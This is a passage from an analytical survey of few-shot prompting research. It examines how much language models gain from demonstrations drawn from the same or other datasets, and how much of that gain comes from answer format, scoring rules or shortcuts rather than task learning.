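Discrimination, the net gain in correct answers among those already readable, contributed little overall, but the balance among discrimination, label space and label format varied with the task. Label space contributed more on datasets with more labels. On news topics and question types, which have four and six labels, it contributed more than the other two parts combined. Discrimination was negative for every model on these datasets and on hate speech. For ChatGPT, however, it was about as large as the other parts on tasks that compare two sentences. Discrimination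 was low overall because demonstrations corrected many readable answers but spoiled about as many others.

When Long and colleagues made every label in the demonstrations wrong, discrimination fell sharply, but the share of answers that became readable hardly changed. A wrong label still shows the model which words it may use, and Long and colleagues suggest that this is why wrong labels do so little damage to the overall score. It's a good explanation for models that write freely, but it can't account for Min and colleagues' results, because their scoring allowed only permitted labels even without demonstrations. In their tests, the demonstrations must have improved the score by changing the probabilities of those labels, for example by correcting a tendency to answer "positive" to almost everything.

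Five demonstrations are also too few to show much about task learning, which became strong in Pan and colleagues' experiments only with more of them. Long and colleagues tried up to 15 demonstrations. GPT-3.5 Instruct, which they call GPT-3, kept improving up to that number, while the other three models did best with five.

The choice of demonstrations made more difference to discrimination. When Long and colleagues used the five training items most similar in meaning to each test item instead of random ones, discrimination rose considerably and the share of readable answers stayed about the same. To find out why, they retrieved similar items only from the wrong classes. These did more harm than random items from the wrong classes, so the models were apparently copying the labels of demonstrations that resembled the test item.

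A model can use the pairing of inputs and labels without learning a general rule for the task, by copying the label of a similar example. For instance, it can label a restaurant review that complains about cold soup by copying the label of another review with the same complaint. Demonstrations from a different dataset will seldom contain such a close match, so a model that gains from them has to be using something more general than the label of a similar example.

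## Commonsense examples for arithmetic questions

If commonsense examples, such as a question about fountain pens, make a model better at arithmetic, the model can't be copying the answer to a similar question. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) ran a small test of whether such examples help text-davinci-002 with arithmetic. Their paper is better known for showing that the model solves many more problems without any demonstrations if its answer begins with "Let's think step by step".

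The borrowed demonstrations were seven multiple-choice questions about everyday life from the CommonsenseQA dataset, each answered with a short chain of thought. One asks what people use to soak up extra ink from a fountain pen. In its chain of thought, the item must be absorbent and only the blotter fits, so the answer is E. Kojima and colleagues placed these demonstrations before problems from two other datasets. AQUA-RAT contains algebra problems with five options, so its answers are also letters. MultiArith contains easier multi-step word problems whose answers are numbers.

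| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 22.4% | 17.7% |
| Commonsense demonstrations with reasoning | 31.9% | 27.0% |
| Zero-shot with "Let's think step by step" | 33.5% | 78.7% |
| Arithmetic demonstrations with reasoning | 39.0% | 88.2% |

The arithmetic demonstrations came from an earlier paper by Jason Wei and colleagues. Kojima and colleagues used the same eight for MultiArith and GSM8K. These were general word problems, not items from MultiArith, so the recovered share for MultiArith is calculated with them instead of demonstrations from that dataset.

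On AQUA-RAT, the commonsense demonstrations recovered 9.5 of a possible 16.6 points (57%), and on MultiArith, 9.3 of 70.5 (13%). Kojima and colleagues also compared the gains with what better prompts could achieve. They concluded that models mostly use demonstrations to infer the repeated format, not the task. This agrees with Min and colleagues' work on random labels.

### Equal gains and unequal shares

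The commonsense demonstrations added almost the same number of points on both datasets. The recovered shares differ because the arithmetic demonstrations helped enormously on MultiArith and only modestly on AQUA-RAT, where the algebra was hard for this model with any prompt. Other reasonable ways of expressing the gain give other answers:

| Measure of the gain from commonsense demonstrations | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
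|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 9.5 | 9.3 |
| Share of the gain from arithmetic demonstrations | 57% | 13% |
| Share of the gain from "Let's think step by step" | 86% | 15% |
| Share of zero-shot errors removed | 12% | 11% |
| Increase relative to the zero-shot score | 42% | 53% |

The second and third rows support the conclusion about format. The first and fourth show no difference between the datasets, and the last slightly favours the dataset with the mismatched format. The recovered share is the right measure of how well commonsense examples replace arithmetic ones. But the claim that models mostly infer the format concerns the effect of the commonsense examples themselves. If models inferred only the format, those examples should have helped little on MultiArith, where the format was wrong.

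However, whether the two gains are nearly equal in points also depends on which zero-shot prompt is the baseline. The zero-shot prompt for MultiArith ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is". When Kojima and colleagues shortened this to "The answer is", the phrase that also closes each demonstration, zero-shot accuracy rose from 17.7% to 22.7%. The commonsense demonstrations gain only 4.3 points on MultiArith over that baseline, and the recovered share falls to 7%. The same change made no difference on AQUA-RAT, so the two gains are no longer close. The shorter wording had a much larger effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where it raised zero-shot accuracy from 12.7% to 54.3%.

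The AQUA-RAT test set is also small. Of its 254 problems, the model solved 57 zero-shot, 81 with commonsense demonstrations and 99 with arithmetic ones. If we treat the scores as independent samples, the 9.5-point gain from commonsense demonstrations has a standard error of about four points, and a 95% interval for the recovered share runs from roughly 15% to 100%. For MultiArith, which has 600 problems and a much larger gain from arithmetic demonstrations, the interval is about 7% to 20%. The true intervals are probably somewhat narrower because every prompt was tested on the same problems, but the 57% recovered share on AQUA-RAT is still a very rough figure.

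These intervals don't include variation between sets of demonstrations, because Kojima and colleagues ran each few-shot condition once, with the demonstrations in one fixed order. Their other results suggest that this variation is a few points. On MultiArith, four of the eight arithmetic demonstrations gave 89.2% and the other four gave 90.5%. All eight gave 93.0% in one comparison but 88.2% in the cross-dataset comparison. A difference of a few points is small next to the 70-point gain from the arithmetic demonstrations on MultiArith, but it matters a lot on AQUA-RAT.

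Similar zero-shot scores also mean different things on the two datasets. Guessing among five options gives 20%, or about 51 of the 254 problems, so the zero-shot model was barely doing better than chance on AQUA-RAT. Guessing a number almost never works, so 17.7% on MultiArith represents real solutions. Suppose the model solves a share k of the AQUA-RAT problems and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

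k + (1 - k) / 5.

By this formula, k rises from 3% to 15% with the commonsense demonstrations, a gain of 12 points instead of 9.5. The recovered share stays at 57% because the correction multiplies every difference by the same factor.

### What the commonsense examples could have taught

The commonsense examples must have helped on AQUA-RAT by doing more than showing that the answer is a letter, because the zero-shot prompt already conveyed this. That prompt ended with "Among A through E, the answer is", and the scoring program took the first capital letter it found in that range.

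The commonsense demonstrations also showed the model how to write out reasoning before choosing, which could account for the entire gain. With the prompt "Let's think step by step", which elicits reasoning without any examples, the model got 85 of the AQUA-RAT problems right, four more than with the commonsense demonstrations. The style of the reasoning may also have mattered. Each commonsense answer describes what the right option must be like and then gives the option that fits, a method that works for any multiple-choice question but only for those.

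On MultiArith, nearly all the improvement came from reasoning before answering. The same eight word problems, with answers but no reasoning, raised accuracy only to 33.8%, while the phrase alone, with no examples, reached 78.7%. The model could therefore already do most of these sums but needed a prompt that made it write out the steps. In the terms of the previous section, the model was recognising a known task, though it had to recognise a way of working rather than a subject.

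Judging by the one output that Kojima and colleagues print, the commonsense demonstrations mostly failed to elicit step-by-step reasoning. The problem says that Paige's class earns a point for every 4 pounds of paper recycled, that Paige recycled 14 pounds and that her friends recycled 2. The model replied in a single sentence, with no calculation, that they would have earned 3 points. The right answer is 4. The model copied neither the reasoning of the seven examples before the problem nor their closing phrase, "The answer is". It seems to have treated the problem as unlike the examples and answered directly. The program could still read the 3, so the error didn't come from an unreadable answer.

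If that output is typical, the result on MultiArith depends less on whether the answers are letters or numbers than on whether the examples prompted the model to calculate. The experiment can't settle this, because the two target datasets differ in difficulty, chance level and whether they list options, as well as in answer type. Kojima and colleagues could have isolated the answer type by adding options to the MultiArith problems, and the effect of reasoning by removing it from the commonsense examples, but they did neither.

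### Arithmetic examples for stronger models

By 2025 most new models wrote out their reasoning when told to, or without being told. Cheng and colleagues tested whether worked arithmetic problems in the prompt still improved the models' results. They used GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of 5,000 competition problems for high-school students, and told the models in every prompt to reason step by step. Their zero-shot condition therefore already included the kind of instruction that had improved text-davinci-002's results on MultiArith the most.

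The apparent benefit on GSM8K came from a scoring program that read the last number in the response instead of the boxed answer. In one case, the model correctly boxed 6 but mentioned 12 afterwards, and the program recorded 12. The demonstrations end with "So the answer is" and the boxed number, so a model that imitates them puts its boxed answer last, where the program reads it.

To find which part of the demonstrations produced this benefit, Cheng and colleagues replaced more and more of each one with "xxx". They masked first the question, then the reasoning as well, and finally the closing phrase too, leaving only the instruction and the answer heading. Accuracy fell at each step. The closing phrase alone still helped, and masking it returned the score to the zero-shot level. They read this as evidence that demonstrations guide the format of the answer. However, the masked runs kept the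 uncorrected scoring, so a drop could mean that the model calculated worse or that it put its last number somewhere else. The result still shows that a few words at the end of an otherwise empty example can raise a score.

Cheng and colleagues found that, under corrected scoring, eight demonstrations rarely beat none, however they were chosen. They tried seven selection methods, including random choice, the problems most similar to the test item, problems with more steps, and mixtures of relevant and varied problems. When they varied the number of demonstrations for two Qwen2.5 models, choosing problems with more steps sometimes beat using none on GSM8K, but by about 0.2 points, or three problems out of 1,319. On MATH, nearly every selection did worse than no demonstrations.

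The demonstrations might have been too elementary for such models, so Cheng and colleagues also used solutions written by two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. These generally worked better than the traditional examples. In a few cases they beat the zero-shot prompt, as when Qwen2.5 72B was given six solutions by Qwen2.5-Max on MATH, but they did not do so consistently.

Cheng and colleagues then damaged the solutions in the demonstrations, leaving the questions intact. They replaced half the tokens with "XXX", shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. In most settings this did little harm, and the 72-billion-parameter model sometimes did slightly better with half the tokens replaced. They conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. But intact demonstrations had given these models almost no gain, so there was almost no gain to lose. The experiment shows that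 the models tolerate garbled solutions, but it's weak evidence about what they would learn from good ones on a problem they could not already solve.

The models respond to the commonsense demonstrations rather than ignoring them, but on average this doesn't improve their arithmetic. The demonstrations lowered accuracy on MATH, and on GSM8K they changed which problems Llama 3.1 8B got wrong, even though the number of errors stayed the same.

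Size alone doesn't predict which models benefit. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters did best with no demonstrations, while the older Qwen-7B, with more than four times as many parameters, gained significantly from them under corrected scoring. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models have seen so much step-by-step reasoning in training that they no longer need to be shown it. This would also explain why the results differ from those of Pan and colleagues, who found that larger models learned more from demonstrations. Their tests used arbitrary labels, which the models could not have learned in training.

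### Tests from 2026

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found an even larger scoring effect on GSM8K. The dataset's solutions end with four hash signs and the answer. They scored each output twice, once with a program that looked for this ending and once by asking the model itself to state only its final number. The outputs were identical under both methods. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten random draws of demonstrations:

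| Demonstrations | Accuracy by the hash-sign rule | Unreadable by that rule | Accuracy when the model restates its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 96.5% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 82.4% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 16.1% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 4.6% | 84.5% |

The fourth column shows that the examples taught the model only how to end its answers, although the second column alone would suggest that they taught it arithmetic. Demonstrations were a poor way to teach even the ending. When the prompt included a written instruction about it, one demonstration was enough to reduce unreadable answers to 0.7%.

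Without demonstrations, this model scored 88.6% when given only the problem and 90.9% when its answer began with "Let's think step by step". Pushkin and colleagues give its best score with GSM8K demonstrations as 83.4%, but their own results include the 87.6% in the table, which is one point below its score on the bare problem, not five. The shortfall is clearer for Mathstral, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics, which scored 83.8% on the bare problem and at most 74.2% with demonstrations from the dataset.

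Most of Mathstral's loss came from the way the solutions were written. When Pushkin and colleagues replaced the dataset's human-written solutions with correct ones that Mathstral had produced, the model scored between 81.6% and 83.6%. Both kinds of demonstration showed the same task, but the human solutions made the model adopt a style in which it worked less well. Someone who saw only the ten-point loss might blame the examples' content.

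Llama 3.1 8B behaved more like text-davinci-002. It scored 67.3% on the bare problem, sometimes because it stated a wrong answer first and then tried to justify it. Demonstrations from the dataset raised this to about 80%, and "Let's think step by step" raised it to 81.4% without any demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore look very useful compared with the bare problem, but they add nothing compared with a prompt that asks for reasoning, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. With one exception, 16 solutions written by Llama itself, with the same phrase at the start, reached 84.4%. This was three points better than the phrase alone, so well-chosen demonstrations could still help this model a little.

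In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) got mixed results on harder problems. They tested newer models on 200 problems from MATH500, a subset of MATH, and repeated each run with five random seeds. As demonstrations, they gave each model three of its own correct solutions to other problems. Accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 87.5% to 68.1% for Ministral 3 8B, but rose from 67.7% to 77.9% for a small Gemma 4 model.

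Gemma's gain probably came from better formatting rather than better mathematics, so it probably doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues. Gemma often failed to put its answer in a box as instructed. When Zhang and colleagues had another language model find the final answer in the outputs marked wrong, Gemma's accuracy without demonstrations rose from 67.7% to about 91%. Formatting errors had therefore lowered its score by roughly 23 points, more than twice what the demonstrations had added. Zhang and colleagues didn't re-score the outputs produced with demonstrations, so the demonstrations may also have improved Gemma's mathematics.

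Ministral lost accuracy for a different reason. In about 15% of its outputs, it answered one of the demonstrations instead of the test question, an error that didn't come from misunderstanding the format or the mathematics. If it would otherwise have solved those problems at its usual rate, this error alone accounts for about 13 of the 19 points lost. The error was much more common with longer demonstrations. With three long solutions to harder problems, about 11,000 tokens in all, Ministral answered a demonstration 64% of the time and accuracy fell to 26.5%. Reducing these to a single solution brought accuracy back to 68.5%.

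Zhang and colleagues also wrote a new version of each test problem, with the same method of solution but a different final answer, and put it in the prompt as a solved example. This worked much better than unrelated examples or none. The gain can't come from the answer format, which unrelated examples show equally well, or from copying the final answer. But following a worked solution to nearly the same problem requires much less than learning to do mathematics from examples, and real datasets seldom supply such a close match. Even these examples hurt performance when repeated until the prompt became very long.

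*MGSM-Pro* (2026) tests grade-school arithmetic in many languages, with changed numbers or added irrelevant sentences. Eight demonstrations from the original training sets raised GPT-OSS 20B's score by 0.8 points on the original problems and by more than five points on problems with irrelevant sentences. Adding irrelevant sentences to the demonstrations made little further difference, so the model didn't need to see examples of ignoring them. Several other models often did worse with demonstrations than without.

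### Advice for reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before replying. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe one of the best known in *DeepSeek-R1*. They report that few-shot prompting consistently lowered its performance, and advise users to describe the problem directly and specify the output format, without examples. They give no measurements alongside this advice. According to Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, OpenAI's guide for its reasoning models also recommends avoiding chain-of-thought prompts. This advice is slightly different, because a prompt can ask for step-by-step reasoning without including examples.

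Wang and colleagues provide some of the missing measurements. They tested five open reasoning models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The demonstrations came from OpenThoughts, a separate collection of problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and a retrieval program chose the ones closest to each test question. Accuracy fell below zero-shot in every case. On AIME, one demonstration lowered it by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, one lowered it by 1 to 5 points, and three by 4 to 8. The study didn't test demonstrations from the target datasets, so we can't calculate a recovered share.

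An unfamiliar style explained much of Mathstral's loss, but it can't be the main reason accuracy fell here. Two of the five models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the demonstrations were in the style they already used, and their accuracy fell too. Wang and colleagues propose that the models copy the steps of a similar problem as if it were the same one, or fail to carry over the part of the method that would have helped.

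The drop in accuracy is better established than this explanation, which rests on individual cases. In one case, the problem involves arranging the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22. The model borrowed from the demonstration the idea of splitting the digits into two groups that each sum to 18. Wang and colleagues call this a misapplied shortcut, but the step was correct. The digits sum to 36, and for the number to be divisible by 11, the digits in odd and even positions must each sum to 18. The model may still have reached this step by poor reasoning.

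They also found that the demonstrations help when the model first compares the example with the new problem, writes down which methods might carry over, and then solves the problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised the AIME score of GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, from 34% to 48%. So the demonstrations did contain something that could help with a new problem, but simply placing them in the prompt conveyed it poorly.

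The advice against examples is too general for tasks that depend on a dataset's conventions. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% without examples to 91.3% with 30. The model could surely recognise a favourable review already, but without examples it could not work out by reasoning where these reviewers drew the line between four stars and five. The only such convention in arithmetic is how to write the answer.

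The advice also doesn't apply to base models, which Cheng and colleagues left out because their outputs were too unstable. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a base model's MATH-500 scores change substantially with the quality and length of the demonstrations, and that longer solutions in the examples generally lead to better results. On harder problems, the examples can limit how long the model reasons, so the developers remove them. The examples apparently determine how much a base model writes before answering. The seven commonsense examples that Kojima and colleagues used each gave two or three short sentences of reasoning, which is enough for commonsense questions but often too little for arithmetic problems with several steps.

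## Question answering and inference with examples from another dataset of the same task

The commonsense and arithmetic datasets differed in too many ways to show why the borrowed examples helped less. When the examples come from another dataset of the same task and share the target's format, any drop in performance should come from differences in subject matter or dataset conventions, such as the typical length of the reference answers.

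*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for reading comprehension, where a model answers a question about a passage. The researchers tested code-davinci-002 on MRQA, a collection of reading datasets converted to one format, using six datasets as sources and six others as targets. Before each test question they put either a fixed set of eight demonstrations, drawn at random from the sources, or eight demonstrations from the target's own training set. The scores are F1, which here measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the reference answer.

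| Target dataset | Source demonstrations | Target demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 86.2 | 85.9 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 67.7 | 68.9 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| RACE (school English exams) | 69.0 | 65.4 |
| RE (relations between people, places and things) | 89.3 | 91.0 |
| TextbookQA (science textbooks) | 84.8 | 82.1 |

Si and colleagues give the average as 77.2 in both conditions, but the six source scores average 77.9, so the source demonstrations may have been slightly better. Either way, changing the dataset did not lower the average score. Si and colleagues suggest that demonstrations mostly specify the task, as Min and colleagues had argued, and give little information about what the inputs will look like.

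However, they didn't test the model on these datasets without demonstrations, so the two columns don't show how much the demonstrations helped. A score of 50 without them would mean that the source demonstrations transferred perfectly and added 27 points. A score of 77 would mean that the demonstrations did almost nothing, so their origin could hardly matter.

Some of their other results suggest that demonstrations helped a little. When the model answered from memory, without a passage, its accuracy on Natural Questions (a set of real Google queries) rose from 37.0% with two demonstrations to 40.5% with 16 and 42.8% with 64. With demonstrations from Natural Questions, it scored 73.0% on TriviaQA and 27.7% on HotpotQA, compared with 73.8% and 29.8% with each dataset's own demonstrations. A loss of two points may be a large part of what the demonstrations contributed, even though it is small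 relative to the total score.

### Adding a zero-shot baseline

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) included the zero-shot baseline. Its benchmark, BOSS, has five tasks, each with one source dataset and three target datasets.

| Task | Source | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | Amazon | DynaSent, SemEval, SST |
| Detecting toxic comments | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen |
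| Inference between sentences | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
| Finding names in text | Few-NERD | CoNLL, E-NER, WNUT |
| Answering questions on a passage | SQuAD | AdvQA, NewsQA, SearchQA |

They tested LLaMA-7B, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The first version of the paper doesn't give the number of demonstrations. Ten of the 15 targets had a training set with texts short enough to supply demonstrations of their own. Averaging the scores for these ten, a mixture of accuracy and F1, gives:

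| Model | Zero-shot | Source demonstrations | Target demonstrations | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 | 99% |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.4 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 133% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 57.1 | 58.6 | 59.7 | 56% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that source demonstrations are generally more effective than target demonstrations, but the design of their benchmark favors the source. They chose source datasets for their size and variety, and targets that were unlike the source and hard for a model trained on it. T5-large, a smaller model trained on the Amazon reviews, scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews but 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a classifier. Such sentences may be poor demonstrations of judging sentiment even when the test sentences are similar. If Yuan and colleagues had also tested the reverse, with DynaSent as the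 source and Amazon reviews as the target, source demonstrations might have done worse.

The averages also combine very different cases. These five show how little the gap between source and target demonstrations means without the zero-shot score:

| Model and target | Zero-shot | Source demonstrations | Target demonstrations | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, CoNLL | 47.0 | 57.1 | 55.8 | 114% |
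| text-davinci-003, ToxiGen | 69.0 | 77.0 | 75.3 | 127% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, WANLI | 49.0 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 102% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, SST | 77.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 | 94% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, NewsQA | 47.7 | 50.4 | 56.6 | 30% |

The gap is less than two points in the first four rows, but only the first two show successful transfer. On WANLI, neither kind of demonstration had an effect we can distinguish from chance, since the gain was half a point on a test set of 5,000 items. On SST, both kinds lowered the score by about two points, so a recovered share of 94% means that the source demonstrations lowered it 94% as much. The gap for LLaMA-7B on CoNLL is tiny because the model couldn't do the task in the required form at all. It scored below 1 in all three conditions.

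Comparing results with the zero-shot score therefore helps distinguish transfer from cases where the model hardly used the demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues' zero-shot prompt listed the permitted labels and gave a template for the answer, so it is a stronger baseline than a bare question. But the template for names was complicated, with a slot for each of eight types, and a few completed examples may have made it easier to follow. Some of the ten points gained on CoNLL could still come from format. Testing source demonstrations with wrong answers in the right template would help to settle this.

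Even a large gain over zero-shot performance can have little to do with learning the task. Civil Comments demonstrations raised LLaMA-7B's score on Civil Comments from 67.7% to 89.7%, but lowered its score on AdvCivil, a set of comments altered to fool a classifier, from 43.7% to 20.2%. Without demonstrations, T0-3B scored 10.6% on Civil Comments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, almost exactly the reverse of LLaMA-7B's scores with demonstrations. The simplest explanation is that T0-3B labeled nearly every comment toxic, and LLaMA-7B with demonstrations labeled nearly every comment benign. Most of Civil Comments is benign and most of AdvCivil is toxic, so labeling nearly everything benign would produce both LLaMA-7B's gain and its loss.

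The choice of dataset mattered most in question answering. On AdvQA and NewsQA together, SQuAD demonstrations recovered 73% of the gain for LLaMA-7B, 55% for text-davinci-003 and only 23% for gpt-3.5-turbo. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ in length and question style, so the original training examples give more precise instructions. This is plausible because F1 penalises a correct answer that is longer or shorter than the reference.

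That seems to contradict Si and colleagues, who found no loss on the same task. The two studies used different models and target datasets, but where the demonstrations came from may matter more. Si and colleagues drew their eight demonstrations from six datasets, including news stories and trivia questions, whereas Yuan and colleagues used only SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia. A model would be less likely to pick up patterns specific to one dataset from a mixed prompt. Neither group varied the number of source datasets, so this is a guess.

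### Shortcuts as a rival to task learning

Good transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that a model has learned the task, because both may reward the same shortcut. Take the inference task, which asks whether a second sentence must be true if the first one is, and this invented pair:

- First sentence: "The waiter thanked the cook."
- Second sentence: "The cook thanked the waiter."

The second sentence of the invented pair doesn't follow from the first, even though all its words appear there. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, shared words are a good sign that the second sentence does follow. A model that has learned to count shared words will therefore get the invented pair wrong, unlike a model that has learned the task. The two models would agree on most MNLI pairs, so a high MNLI score can't show which one we have.

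HANS is a test set in which the two sentences always share many words, but the second follows from the first in only half of the pairs. A model that relies on word overlap answers yes every time and scores 50%, no better than guessing. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) tested seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on the part of HANS where the second sentence reuses the words of the first in any order. Each model was given 16 demonstrations from MNLI. The researchers removed MNLI's neutral pairs so that both datasets had two answers, and they used forced decoding, so no errors came from output that couldn't be read as an answer.

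With ten different draws of demonstrations, the largest model averaged 71.4% on MNLI and 56.7% on HANS. But the best draw reached 72.3% on HANS, and four of the ten did well. The model, the test items and the task were the same in every run, so the choice of 16 examples must have determined whether the model avoided the shortcut. The smaller models stayed close to 50%. Demonstrations from RTE, a smaller inference dataset, gave 61.7% on RTE and 60.5% on HANS. That gap is small mainly because the model wasn't very good at RTE, where always choosing the more common label scores 52.7%.

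Mosbach and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models (trained their weights further) on 16 examples. Earlier researchers, including Si and colleagues, had found that fine-tuned models relied on shortcuts more than prompted ones did, but they had compared large prompted models with much smaller fine-tuned ones. At 30 billion parameters, the two methods scored about the same on HANS when Mosbach and colleagues kept the fine-tuned version that did best on MNLI. When they kept the version that did best on HANS, fine-tuning scored ten points higher, though this choice uses the test set. Leaving the weights unchanged, as prompting does, therefore doesn't seem to be enough to protect a model from shortcuts.

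Si and colleagues ran the whole of HANS with code-davinci-002 and 16 MNLI demonstrations. The model scored 77.6% on MNLI and 75.3% on HANS, which looks like nearly complete success. The breakdown is less reassuring:

| How the second sentence is built | Accuracy when it follows | Accuracy when it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the first sentence in any order | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| A run of consecutive words from the first sentence | 84.0% | 53.7% |
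| A complete phrase or clause from the first sentence | 87.2% | 42.2% |

A model relying purely on a shortcut would score 100% in the middle column and 0% in the last. The first row, which covers the waiter and cook example, shows no sign of this pattern, but the other two rows partly show it. Mosbach and colleagues compare code-davinci-002's 75.3% with OPT's 56.7%. This understates the difference between the models, because OPT was tested only on the kind of pair in the first row, where code-davinci-002 averaged 92.4%.

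A small drop from MNLI to HANS is also a poor measure of robustness. RoBERTa, a fine-tuned model with 354 million parameters, lost 12 points and code-davinci-002 lost only 2.3, but RoBERTa still scored higher on HANS, at 77.1%. Its drop was larger because it scored much higher on MNLI.

Si and colleagues think the remaining bias most likely comes from pretraining. Zero-shot scores on HANS would have helped to check this, since a bias that appears without demonstrations can't have come from them. Another of their experiments suggests that demonstrations can add to this bias. The task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, with demonstrations from QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora. The test set was PAWS, whose pairs have nearly the same words but often different meanings. Going from four demonstrations to 16 raised accuracy on QQP from 78.2% to 83.5% but lowered it on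 PAWS from 80.5% to 73.7%.

The model seems to have learned something from the extra examples that was true of QQP but misleading on PAWS. The obvious candidate is how many words the two questions share. Label frequency is another, as it was for LLaMA-7B on the toxic comments. The experiment used only one set of demonstrations of each size, so the drop could also be partly due to chance. Mosbach and colleagues report that always giving the more common answer scores 71.8% on this version of PAWS, so the model barely beat that baseline with 16 demonstrations.

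### Shifting the test items

Natural datasets differ in many ways at once, and a model may have seen them in pretraining. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) largely avoided these problems by using nine artificial tasks, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. Programs generated the items, so de Wynter could make the test items gradually less like the demonstrations, for example by changing the size of the maze. De Wynter tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE with up to 100 demonstrations.

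Accuracy usually peaked with 50 or 100 demonstrations, far more than the eight or 16 in the studies above. It fell as the test items differed more from the demonstrations, and the size of the drop depended on the style of the prompt. Lines fitted to accuracy against the size of this difference had an average slope of -1.4 for prompts with step-by-step reasoning and -0.4 for demonstrations without any instruction. GPT-4o with reasoning had the steepest average slope, -2.7. These figures varied a lot between tasks.

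De Wynter concludes that the models pick up regularities in the prompt rather than a rule that holds wherever the test items come from. But this design includes zero-shot prompts and no demonstrations from the shifted distributions, the opposite gap from the one in Si and colleagues' design. Without such demonstrations, we can't tell whether accuracy fell because the demonstrations no longer matched or because the new items were harder.

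Format may also explain some of the loss. De Wynter counted every answer in the wrong format as an error. Excluding unreadable answers made the extra sensitivity of step-by-step prompts hard to see. De Wynter treats this as a distortion caused by the exclusion, but the models may have failed to follow the required format more often on unfamiliar items.

In one variation, de Wynter replaced the words of the instruction with random words. Accuracy started low, but with enough demonstrations it came close to the accuracy with a sensible instruction, so the models must have been getting the task from the examples. In another variation, GPT-4o's prompts contained only demonstrations with a negative label, and on average it did at least as well as with both labels. It can't have been comparing positive and negative examples. The task description included in most of the prompts may have been enough.

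### Newer models

GPT-4o was released in 2024, and the models in the other experiments are older. More recent tests show that newer models can still make good use of examples when a task requires them. *MatheMagic* (2025) sets mathematics problems with altered rules, which a model can't solve by applying prior knowledge. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off. Two small Qwen2.5 models showed no clear improvement, and Llama 3 8B improved at first but dropped sharply after 128 examples.

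Such models may need no demonstrations for ordinary reading comprehension, as with grade-school arithmetic. Cross-dataset tests are therefore more informative on tasks where the model does poorly without demonstrations.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a set of problems about dates and clock times, has baselines that would suit a test of examples from another dataset. It compares a plain zero-shot prompt, a zero-shot prompt that specifies the required output, and the second prompt with two, four or eight examples of the problem type being tested. It also scores the format of each answer separately from its correctness. Examples raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score from 10.2% to 51.8%, but going from four to eight made no difference for Mistral, and in several settings models gave many answers that were correctly formatted but wrong. Replacing the examples with ones from another dataset, while keeping the same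 instruction, would show how much of a gain like Qwen's remains.

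## Writing text from tables and triples

In the reading and inference experiments, the examples and the test items mostly shared a layout, so the results say little about whether a skill survives a change of format. Data-to-text generation is a better place to look. The task is to express the content of a table, a set of triples or some other structured input in a sentence or two, and the same content can be written out in many ways. (Going from text to triples is a separate task with its own difficulties.)

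Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Few-Shot Data-to-Text Generation via Unified Representation and Multi-Source Learning*, trained a model to describe tables and then gave it triples and attribute-value pairs, which looked like the training tables in only one of two conditions. The model was fine-tuned, so the results bear on few-shot prompting only by analogy. The training items correspond to source demonstrations, but there were 120,761 of them, and the model, T5-base, has only 220 million parameters. "Zero-shot" is also used more loosely in this work, to mean that the model has seen no examples from the target dataset, though it may have trained on another.

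### Five datasets and one format

| Dataset | Input | Text to write | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | Highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table, with the page and section titles | One sentence describing the cells | 120,761 |
| DART | Triples on many subjects | A description of all the facts | 30,526 |
| WebNLG | Triples from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia | A description of all the facts | 18,102 |
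| E2E | Attribute-value pairs about a restaurant | A description of the restaurant | 33,525 |
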